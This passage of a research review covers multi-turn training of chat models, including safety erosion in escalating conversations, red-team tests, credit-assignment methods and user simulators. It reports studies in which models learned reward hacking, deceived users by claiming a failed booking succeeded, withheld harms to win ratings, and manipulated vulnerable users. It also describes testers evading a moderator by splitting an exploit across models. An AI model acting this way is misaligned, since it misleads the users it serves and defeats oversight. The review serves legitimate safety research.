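This failure seems more likely to come from a lack of escalating conversations in the training data than from labels that judge a single turn. In the DPO row, Qwen's safety rose from 46.1% to 80.2% once the training histories contained such conversations, even though DPO only compares one reply with another. By the last round, the history shows the whole escalation, so a rater can reject a harmful answer without seeing later turns. Later turns could in principle help with judging earlier replies, which look harmless until the user builds on them. MTSA takes later turns into account, but it did no better than DPO on Llama. On Qwen, it was 4.6 points safer than DPO but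 refused more harmless requests, and both methods needed special adjustments to work on that model.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests that use both single messages and whole conversations on the same subjects. In the conversations, an older Claude model plays a user with a persona and aims specified by Anthropic's policy experts. The test for suicide and self-harm also covers users in distress, who may not be hiding anything.

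| Subject | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

The first column gives the share of harmless replies. The others use a stricter standard, the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In the self-harm conversations, for example, Anthropic's reviewers objected to replies that acknowledged self-harm as a source of relief, even when the same replies discouraged it. The tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

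On claude.ai, a system prompt with safety instructions closed most of the gap for self-harm and child safety. The model there still refused only 0.34% of harmless single messages across all subjects. Without that prompt, recent Claude models don't show clear progress. Their scores on self-harm conversations range from 54% to 69%, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points.

Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and found two recurring problems. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A clarifying question might have prevented the first problem. The second looks more like sycophancy, even when the user hides their aim.

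OpenAI had acknowledged a similar weakness a year earlier. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) states that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT first directs a user in crisis to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

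OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many unsafe responses remain. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the added safety context. OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6 Astra is more robust, "including across longer trajectories". It gives a refusal rate of 91.5% in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure isn't specific to long conversations.

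### More attempts

A model has more chances to fail in a conversation than in a single reply, which could explain part of the gap. If each reply had a 99.3% chance of being appropriate, independently of the others, all ten replies in a conversation would be appropriate about 93% of the time. The 60% in Anthropic's self-harm test is much lower, but the stricter grading may account for some of the difference.

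ShallowDefend's experiments allow a better comparison. Before training, the researchers sampled twelve answers from their models to each direct harmful request, and at most 9% of the requests produced even one harmful answer. The same models failed 31–43% of the time in a single run when scripted conversations built up to requests from the same collection. The training conversations, built in the same way, had at most seven rounds, so the direct requests had more attempts and still succeeded far less often. However, the direct requests were repeated without rewording, and the more varied wording of the conversations may explain some of the remaining difference.

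### Opponents who adapt

In ShallowDefend's tests, the user's messages are fixed in advance. If the model refuses in the second round, the script continues regardless, whereas a real attacker would respond to the refusal. The safety figures therefore apply to replayed attacks and may be too high for live ones, a limitation Ma, Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The tests of STREAM and THRD used attackers that respond to the model's replies. Removing THRD's rule of refusing everything after one refusal raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, so some attacks succeeded after an initial refusal. But neither test used an attacker built to defeat the specific defence, and Ma, Xu and colleagues warn that attacks optimised against THRD's prompts or scoring could work better.

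Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1's deployed cybersecurity safeguards. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan sought answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions in chat, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without obtaining a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. These results are encouraging for a large model with several layers of protection, but they cover one field and provide little evidence of how well STREAM or THRD would withstand such attacks.

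In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model, while Fable 5.1 never saw the overall objective. A moderator can't detect an aim that never appears in the dialogue it reads. OpenAI has begun to address the related problem of warning signs spread across separate chats. A model writes short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. For now, the notes cover only self-harm and harm to others.

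## Training on the outcome of a whole conversation

A model can learn from later turns if a training method scores finished conversations and then works out how much credit each reply deserves. Two such methods, MTPO and REFUEL, appeared in 2024, and CollabLLM followed in 2025. Later methods try to divide the credit more precisely or to avoid simulating users during training.

### Choosing replies for their later effects

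All of these methods rely on the value Q(h, y), the average result of conversations that reach history h and continue with reply y. In the reinforcement learning objective, this value replaces the reward model's score for the next reply:

maximise the average of Q(h, y) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here πₜ is the policy at the start of the current training step, and η is the step size. A larger η lets the policy move further. As in ordinary RLHF, the best policy has a known form:

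πₜ₊₁(y | h) = πₜ(y | h) · e^(η · Q(h, y)) / Z(h)

Q depends on which model writes the later replies, so it changes during training. Suppose a direct answer is right 60% of the time, while a clarifying question leads to the right answer only 40% of the time because the model often misuses what the user tells it. Training will at first favour the direct answer. If the model then learns to use the user's information and the 40% rises to 90%, the question becomes the better reply, but training can reinforce it only if the model still asks it sometimes. Developers therefore have to estimate Q again each time they update the model.

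*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical theorem to show why improving one reply at a time works even when the later replies are changing too. The theorem requires that, for every history, the new policy's replies have an average Q at least as high as the old policy's, with Q measured as if the old policy will write the rest of the conversation. If the new policy then writes only the first reply, the conversation is at least as good on average. If it also writes the second, the same argument applies to every history it might have reached. Repeating this for each round replaces the old policy completely without making the conversation worse on average. The guarantee assumes exact values of Q, which no experiment has.

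### Comparing complete conversations

Lang and colleagues designed multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) for tasks where a judge can choose between two conversations but can't easily score either one. The judge sees two complete conversations that start from the same opening.

The usual next step would be to fit a reward model to these choices, but a single score per conversation can't represent every pattern of preference. Suppose three raters compare three lessons on the same topic. The first ranks them lecture, quiz, discussion; the second quiz, discussion, lecture; and the third discussion, lecture, quiz. Two of the three raters prefer the lecture to the quiz, two prefer the quiz to the discussion, and two prefer the discussion to the lecture. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three.

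MTPO instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

maximise over π the smallest value, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. In the example, the teacher would pick one of the three lessons at random, since this wins half of all comparisons against any rival.

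MTPO defines Q(h, y) as the chance that a conversation continuing from h with y beats one that the current policy writes from the opening. It then makes replies with a high Q more likely, while penalizing moves too far from the original model. The rival conversation doesn't have to pass through h, so Q compares a reply with other routes through the conversation as well as with other replies at that point. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium, and their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. The proof covers a version that stores a separate value for every history, but a language model has to approximate those values with a neural network.

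They tested the method in Education Dialogue, where a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion. The teacher isn't told which way at the start. They used Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to generate the example conversations and the preferences. The models they trained were T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. MTPO-τ in the table is a variant that generates more varied conversations for comparison by mixing the current policy with the original model.

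| Comparison, with Gemini Ultra as judge | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations beats RLHF on single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats RLHF on single replies | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ beats RLHF on whole conversations | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The range appears because the paper gives two figures for the same comparison, 95.1% and, from the other side, 6.9% for the loser.)

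These margins are large, but Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The margins show that the teacher learned to score higher with this judge, but they don't establish whether a student would learn more.

The two single-reply baselines differed in what the judge saw. In one, the judge compared two replies from the same round and estimated their effect on the rest of the conversation, much as a human rater might. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies, and the judge compared the results. With a smaller model as judge, RLHF trained on the judge's estimates beat RLHF trained on actual continuations in 51.5% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. This suggests that the judge not seeing the rest of the conversation isn't the only problem with single-reply labels. RLHF on whole conversations beat both baselines, in about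 60% and 59% of comparisons.

Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates based on continuations go out of date as the policy changes. They also point out that comparing two replies to the same history doesn't show whether a different route through the conversation would have been better. On this account, a label that takes later turns into account helps only if those turns come from conversations with a model similar to the current one.

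In the second setting, Car Dealer, the model sells a car and the result is the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the price itself averaged 58.4. MTPO averaged 57.1 when trained only on exact comparisons of which conversation had the higher price, and 58.6 with a preference model fitted to stored comparisons. RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same kind of data averaged 53.2. Comparisons were therefore nearly as informative as prices. The reward doesn't measure whether the buyer got a good deal.

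### Branching from one history

REFUEL makes a narrower comparison, between two conversations that branch from the same history. Gao and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Let the current policy talk with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen round.
2. Draw two replies, y and y′, to the history h at that point.
3. Finish both conversations with the current policy and the simulated user.
4. Score the finished conversations with an existing reward model, giving r and r′.
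5. Adjust the policy so that its change in log-probabilities matches the difference in reward.

The last step minimises this loss over all the pairs:

( (1/η) · [ log( π(y | h) / πₜ(y | h) ) − log( π(y′ | h) / πₜ(y′ | h) ) ] − (r − r′) )²

The constant Z(h) cancels, as in DPO, so REFUEL doesn't need a second network to estimate values. This saves memory and removes a source of instability.

Suppose only two replies are possible, each with a probability of 50%. The conversation that follows the first receives a reward of 0.8, the one that follows the second receives 0.3, and the step size η is 1. The loss is zero when the log-probability of the first reply rises by 0.5 relative to the second. Its odds are then e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so the probabilities become about 62% and 38%. With a step size of 2, they would become about 73% and 27%.

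Chance can make a single pair misleading, but its effects average out over many pairs. Suppose the researchers continue the same two replies again and get rewards of 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1. A squared loss is smallest at the average of its targets, and the two differences average 0.2, so the probabilities would settle at about 55% and 45%.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data covers, as long as the regression is accurate. The coverage condition limits REFUEL to improving the balance among behaviors the model already produces sometimes. If the model never produces a clarifying question, none of the branches will contain one, and REFUEL can't learn that asking would help.

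In the main experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on conversations of up to five rounds, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the original 8B model in 500 test conversations. The table includes versions that used the same regression loss but took histories from a stored dataset, or optimised only the final reply.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
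|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored histories, final reply only | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored histories, rest of conversation | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Own histories, final reply only | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL (own histories, rest of conversation) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

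The first four rows separate two problems that single-turn training usually combines. Training on the model's own histories, which removes covariate shift, raised the average by about 2.7 points. Rewarding the rest of the conversation, which single-turn training ignores, raised it by about the same amount, and doing both raised it by about 5. These figures suggest that roughly half of the gain comes from rewarding the rest of the conversation, but the split is only approximate because a win rate measured on 500 conversations typically varies by about two points by chance.

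Gao and colleagues emphasise that REFUEL beats the 70B model in long conversations, by 4.2 points in round 4 and 3.2 in round 5. Those leads aren't much larger than chance could produce, and the 70B model has the higher average. The contrast with the model in the first row is more convincing, because that model had the best first reply of the four trained versions but fell below the original model in the last two rounds.

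In a simpler test, the researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so that a reply could affect the model's own later replies but not the user's. REFUEL again did best, winning 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's HH dataset and 79.6% on the dataset from the main experiment. On the latter, rewarding the rest of the conversation from stored histories won only 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for optimising the final reply alone. Rewarding the rest of the conversation can evidently make training worse when the model being trained did not generate the histories.

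### Sampling possible futures

CollabLLM, described by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, gives each reply a score of its own by simulating what might come next. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article they want to write. The score for a reply is

score(h, y) = average of R over simulated conversations that continue from h with y

and the result of each conversation is

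R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference, for example by running code against tests. The middle term penalises text that the user has to read or write. λ scales this penalty, which is capped at 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The researchers use these scores to select replies for the model to imitate, to build preference pairs for DPO, or as rewards for PPO.

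Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so CollabLLM stops after a window of w further rounds. It scores the reply alone when w = 0, and looks about as far ahead as double-turn preferences do when w = 1. On a document-writing task, Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three rounds with rewards for the immediate reply. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, and longer windows generally improved the results. They chose two rounds as a good balance between benefit and computation.

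This comparison is directly relevant to the single-turn label because the version with w = 0 used the same three ingredients in its reward. In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code straight away, and also converts everything to lower case and removes common words without being asked. The other asks which tokeniser the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the simulation continued for two or three rounds.

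Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They compared the trained model with the original model, and with the original model given a prompt that encouraged questions.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
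| Code: share passing tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Maths: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports average relative improvements over the prompted model of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. In absolute terms, task performance improved by between 1.8 and 4 points. The larger gain in interactivity is less surprising, because training rewarded interactivity directly.

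The model's tendency to ask for clarification carried over to a reading test whose questions are labeled as ambiguous or clear. After training on the coding task, the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. But it directly answered only 72.3% of the clear questions, down from 90.4%, so unnecessary requests for clarification nearly tripled despite the token penalty.

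Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight rounds. CollabLLM still raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users took 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model, and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% scored their document between 9 and 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Ratings of the conversation rose over time with CollabLLM but fell with the untrained model between rounds 6 and 9.

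Participants rated their own writing, so the study measures how they felt about the documents, not how good other readers found them. Because participants had to complete at least eight rounds, the time saved may come more from quicker rounds than from fewer of them. Some complaints are familiar from other research on clarifying questions. One participant wrote that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The prompted model received a stronger version of this complaint, while a user of the untrained model wrote that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

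### Learning values from logged conversations

REFUEL and CollabLLM both depend on a simulated user who answers as a real one would. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, avoid having one in the training loop. Their method, IterPO, works from records of complete conversations:

1. Deploy the current model and record its conversations, including how each one ended.
2. Label every reply with the reward that came after it, discounted for delay.
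3. Fit a model to these labels, so that it predicts the later reward for any reply to any history.
4. Use this model as the reward model in ordinary single-reply reinforcement learning.
5. Deploy the new policy and start again.

Suppose a customer's problem is solved after the model's fifth reply, the solution is worth 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value by 0.95. The fifth reply gets a label of 1 and the first gets 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Many conversations will start with similar first replies but end differently, and the fitted model learns the average of those replies' labels.

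The fourth step uses the same tools as single-turn RLHF. The policy writes one reply and receives one score, without access to the continuation. If the score is a good estimate of Q, optimising one reply at a time loses no foresight, which narrows down what could be wrong with single-turn training. Jiang and colleagues report that IterPO outperformed both single-reply and whole-conversation baselines in six negotiation tasks, where a fixed language model played the other party.

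If a model nearly always answers in the same way, its logs contain little evidence about the alternatives, and the fitted values will be unreliable for replies it rarely writes. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the model's style while collecting data, but the logs then come from a different policy, which makes the values harder to estimate.

### Dividing credit among replies

An algorithm that trains on a single score for a whole conversation must assign credit to each reply. The simplest rule gives every reply the same credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, can do this. It samples several conversations from the same opening, compares each score with the group's average, and makes all the replies in above-average conversations more likely.

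Training on the outcome of a whole conversation also reinforces the bad replies in good conversations. Suppose a conversation has ten replies, and each adds or subtracts a random amount from the total score, with the same spread and independently of the others. Each reply then accounts for a tenth of the variance in the score, and the rest is noise when judging that reply. The noise averages out over many conversations, but training requires more conversations when they are longer.

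Comparing several replies to the same history would make it easier to tell how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but by default conversations share only their opening, and their histories differ after the first reply. Trying four replies at every point in a ten-round conversation would take 4¹⁰, or about a million, conversations. REFUEL keeps the number down by branching in only one round.

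Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, combine two cheaper signals instead. They train models for emotional support conversations, in which a simulated user starts with three kinds of need: to have their situation understood, to have their feelings acknowledged, and to get active help. A judge model tracks how much of each need remains. If the remaining needs are x, y and z, the distance from a fully supported state is

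d = √(x² + y² + z²)

The immediate reward for a reply is how much it reduces this distance. The return is the immediate reward plus all later rewards in the conversation, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round.

Suppose the distance starts at 10, and three replies change it to 7.5, then 8, then 5.

| Reply | Distance afterwards | Immediate reward | Return | Score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
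| First | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.73 | 5 |
| Second | 8 | −0.5 | 2.35 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The second reply made things slightly worse at the time. It may have been a mistake, or a painful question that made the third reply possible. The immediate reward penalizes it, the return gives it credit for the recovery, and the whole-conversation score doesn't distinguish it from the other replies.

MICA averages the two signals after putting them on comparable scales. It compares each return with the returns of other conversations in the same round, because returns vary systematically with the stage of the conversation. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so it compares each of them with every reply in the group:

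credit = 0.5 · (return − average return in that round) / spread + 0.5 · (immediate reward − average immediate reward) / spread

Each spread is the standard deviation of the values in that comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested weights from 0 to 1 for the return, and weights between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best.

The results are scores on EMPA, the benchmark used to build the training environment. "Immediate rewards only" is a version of another algorithm, REINFORCE++.

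| Model | Before training | GRPO, whole-conversation score | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO received the sum of the same immediate rewards, so it had the same judge and the same information about each conversation. Its lower scores therefore show that spreading credit evenly hurts performance. The third column shows that rewarding each reply for its immediate effect did better than rewarding whole conversations for all four models, which counts somewhat against the view that training must look ahead. Adding the return raised scores by another 4.6 to 7.9 points, though the two versions also scale the rewards differently.

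Immediate rewards worked this well because the judge scored progress towards the user's needs after every reply, which gives much more information than a rater's choice of the nicer of two messages. Zhang and colleagues name the need for such detailed feedback as their main limitation, since few real settings supply it. The gains were also much smaller on tests scored differently from the training environment. Qwen3 32B improved by 15.3 points on EMPA but by only 1.7 on each of two other tests of emotional understanding. Replacing the judge model during training changed EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so MICA probably didn't just learn the quirks of one judge. However, all three judges were language models and might share some quirks.

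Other methods try to assign credit to each reply using less feedback. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a complete reply as one action and trains a second network to estimate its value. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says this value is difficult to estimate in chat because users' reactions vary so much, so it derives a reward for each reply from the final result instead. *MIMESIS* (2026) supplements the scores with coaching notes on individual replies, based on a simulated user's thoughts and reactions. The notes guide the model during training but don't appear in the history it uses to write its replies.

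More exact credit might not produce most of the benefit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains in LLM agents mainly to sustaining long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better individual steps. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agents were allowed fewer interactions. If chat models behave similarly, outcome training would mostly make them better at recovering from errors, and users who give up after one bad reply would see little of the improvement.

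### When the reward is wrong

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They began with ordinary single-reply training. The reward rose throughout, but performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark of support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step. By then about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many combined several questions or ended by offering the patient two options. Each habit is harmless once, but the model used them almost regardless of what the patient had written.

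The researchers expected that longer training conversations might help. A reward model that sees three earlier replies beginning with "Okay" has a chance to mark down the fourth. They tested this as follows:

1. Start from a real counselling conversation and have the model write a reply.
2. Have another model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, write the patient's next message.
3. Continue until the model has written up to four replies.
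4. Score each reply given the conversation so far, and average the scores.
5. Give every reply in the conversation the same credit, based on that average.

MindEval scores again rose at first and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the model developed some of the same habits, including the stacked questions.

This experiment removed covariate shift and included the model's own earlier replies in the reward model's input, but it didn't reward an outcome. The score was an average of four judgements, each made on a reply before the patient had answered it. The result is good evidence that multi-round training can't correct a flawed reward for single replies, but it doesn't show whether a measure of how the patient was doing at the end would have been harder to exploit.

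The remedy that worked was to change the reward during training. In Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, a second model reads a sample of conversations every five steps, looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a rule against them. A judge then checks every reply against the current rules, and each violation lowers the reward by 0.5. In multi-round training, each broken rule is penalized once per conversation, even if several replies break it. MindEval scores stayed high with these penalties. The paper gives exact figures for the single-reply experiment, where the final score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them.

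Fixing the reward model beforehand worked less well. The researchers retrained it with about 15,000 added preference pairs that targeted the known habits, but the new policy mostly exploited different ones. Dynalize can recognise a habit only after it has appeared in several conversations.

### Outcomes that reward steering the user

A score for the whole conversation creates another opportunity for reward hacking, because a model can raise it by changing what the user does. Suppose a user is undecided about an expensive extended warranty, and the reward is the rating they give at the end. People who buy the warranty rate the conversation 0.9 on average, since they feel they have settled something, and people who don't buy it rate it 0.6. After a balanced reply 30% buy, and after a reply that leaves out the drawbacks 60% do. The values are

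balanced reply: 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.69

one-sided reply: 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.78

A perfect estimate of Q would be higher for the one-sided reply, but a rater who saw only the two replies might well have chosen the balanced one.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this behaviour in simulations (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, in conversations of one or two rounds. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts on the decision and reports back. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

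The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, since they decided in advance that the harmful choice would please the user. The result shows what training does when harmful choices please users, but not how often they do. Some of their other results came from single-round conversations, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long horizon. In a simulated therapy setting, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users were open to such manipulation, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with the rest. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

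Recording the reward later can also prevent deception. In another of their settings, a booking tool fails and the model learns to tell the user that the booking succeeded, because the user can't see the error and gives a thumbs-up. A reward recorded after the user had tried to check in would have penalised the lie. The reward should reflect whether the user would still want the outcome after finding out what happened.

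Time spent in conversation is easy to measure but is a poor outcome by this standard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long exchanges between chatbots and users who had been drawn into delusions. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient also preceded longer conversations. These are correlations, and users who were already attached may have both invited such messages and stayed longer. But a model that learned values from these logs, with length as the reward, would assign high values to these replies. CollabLLM's penalty on tokens instead discourages long conversations. IterPO accepts any outcome the developer records, and Jiang and colleagues give the number of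 purchases as one example.

*MONA* (2025) proposes giving up some foresight to avoid this. Its method optimises one step at a time, and the reward for each step combines the immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a strategy whose benefit the overseer can't see. IterPO also trains on single replies, but its forecast comes from recorded results, which include the effects of any manipulation that worked.

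In effect, MONA's overseer is a rater who labels one reply and tries to predict the rest of the conversation. Lang and colleagues' first baseline in Education Dialogue was similar, since the judge estimated how each reply would affect the whole lesson. RLHF on whole conversations beat this baseline in 55% of comparisons with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one. These results give a rough idea of how much this kind of protection could reduce performance when the overseer predicts badly.

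## Where the user's later turns come from

Training on whole conversations requires a source for the user's later turns. Developers can have a language model play the user, or they can use logs of real conversations. A simulated user can respond to anything the new model writes, but perhaps not as a person would. Logs record how real people responded to an older model, and nobody knows how they would have answered a different reply.

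### How simulated users differ from people

Most simulators are ordinary chat models prompted to act as a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks and talked to the same customer-service agent.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and made fewer accusations. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

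Better prompts don't easily fix this. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Asking for terse messages, or showing the simulator real ones, changed such averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt for GPT-5-mini, which made some habits more human but lowered the model's overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and took a first step towards closing it by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

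### Training against different simulators

An unrealistic simulator might still train a good assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training assistants that differed only in the simulator they talked to. Each assistant started as the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in the main comparison each simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

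The simulator received a goal hidden from the assistant, such as rewriting a text concisely. The simulator and the assistant exchanged messages for up to five rounds. Two judge models with access to the goal then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

Three of the simulators were role-playing models, each meant to be more realistic than the last. The fourth was fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat to predict what real users write next. Suh and colleagues first compared the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three other judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements.

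| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model, with real users' opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model, with personas such as an impatient user | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

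The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator performed best, with its largest advantages in creative writing, role-play and editing. In maths and coding, it did not differ significantly from the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator. WildBench comes from WildChat, the same collection used to train the fine-tuned simulator, which may have favoured that simulator.

The user study avoided this problem. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five rounds. In each round, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from that reply.

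| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-playing model made no detectable difference to people. They often described replies from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long when they wanted a brief answer.

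Participants labeled one turn at a time, and the shared history mixed replies from both assistants, so the study measured which replies people prefer during a conversation. It can't show which assistant would have produced the better document on its own. Role-playing simulators can still be useful, since CollabLLM trained with one and raised its users' satisfaction.

### Scale and predictability

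Using a larger role-playing model as the simulator made little difference. With personas, the original simulator gave a win rate of 61.3% over the untrained assistant, and newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 60.0% and 63.3%. Fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real messages more accurately.

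They also tested each assistant with simulators that weren't used to train it. The scores below are the judges' averages, converted to a 100-point scale. The last row uses a simulator trained on conversations from a different period and with different assistants.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
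| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In tests with only the role-playing model, the trained assistants look equally good. With the fine-tuned simulators, the scores in the second and fourth columns differ by about 10 points. However, the role-play-trained assistant still scores 12 points above the untrained one, although people saw no difference between them. The same judges supplied the training reward, so the assistants may have learned to score well with them. Testing across simulators seems useful for ranking assistants but less useful for predicting how much difference people will notice.

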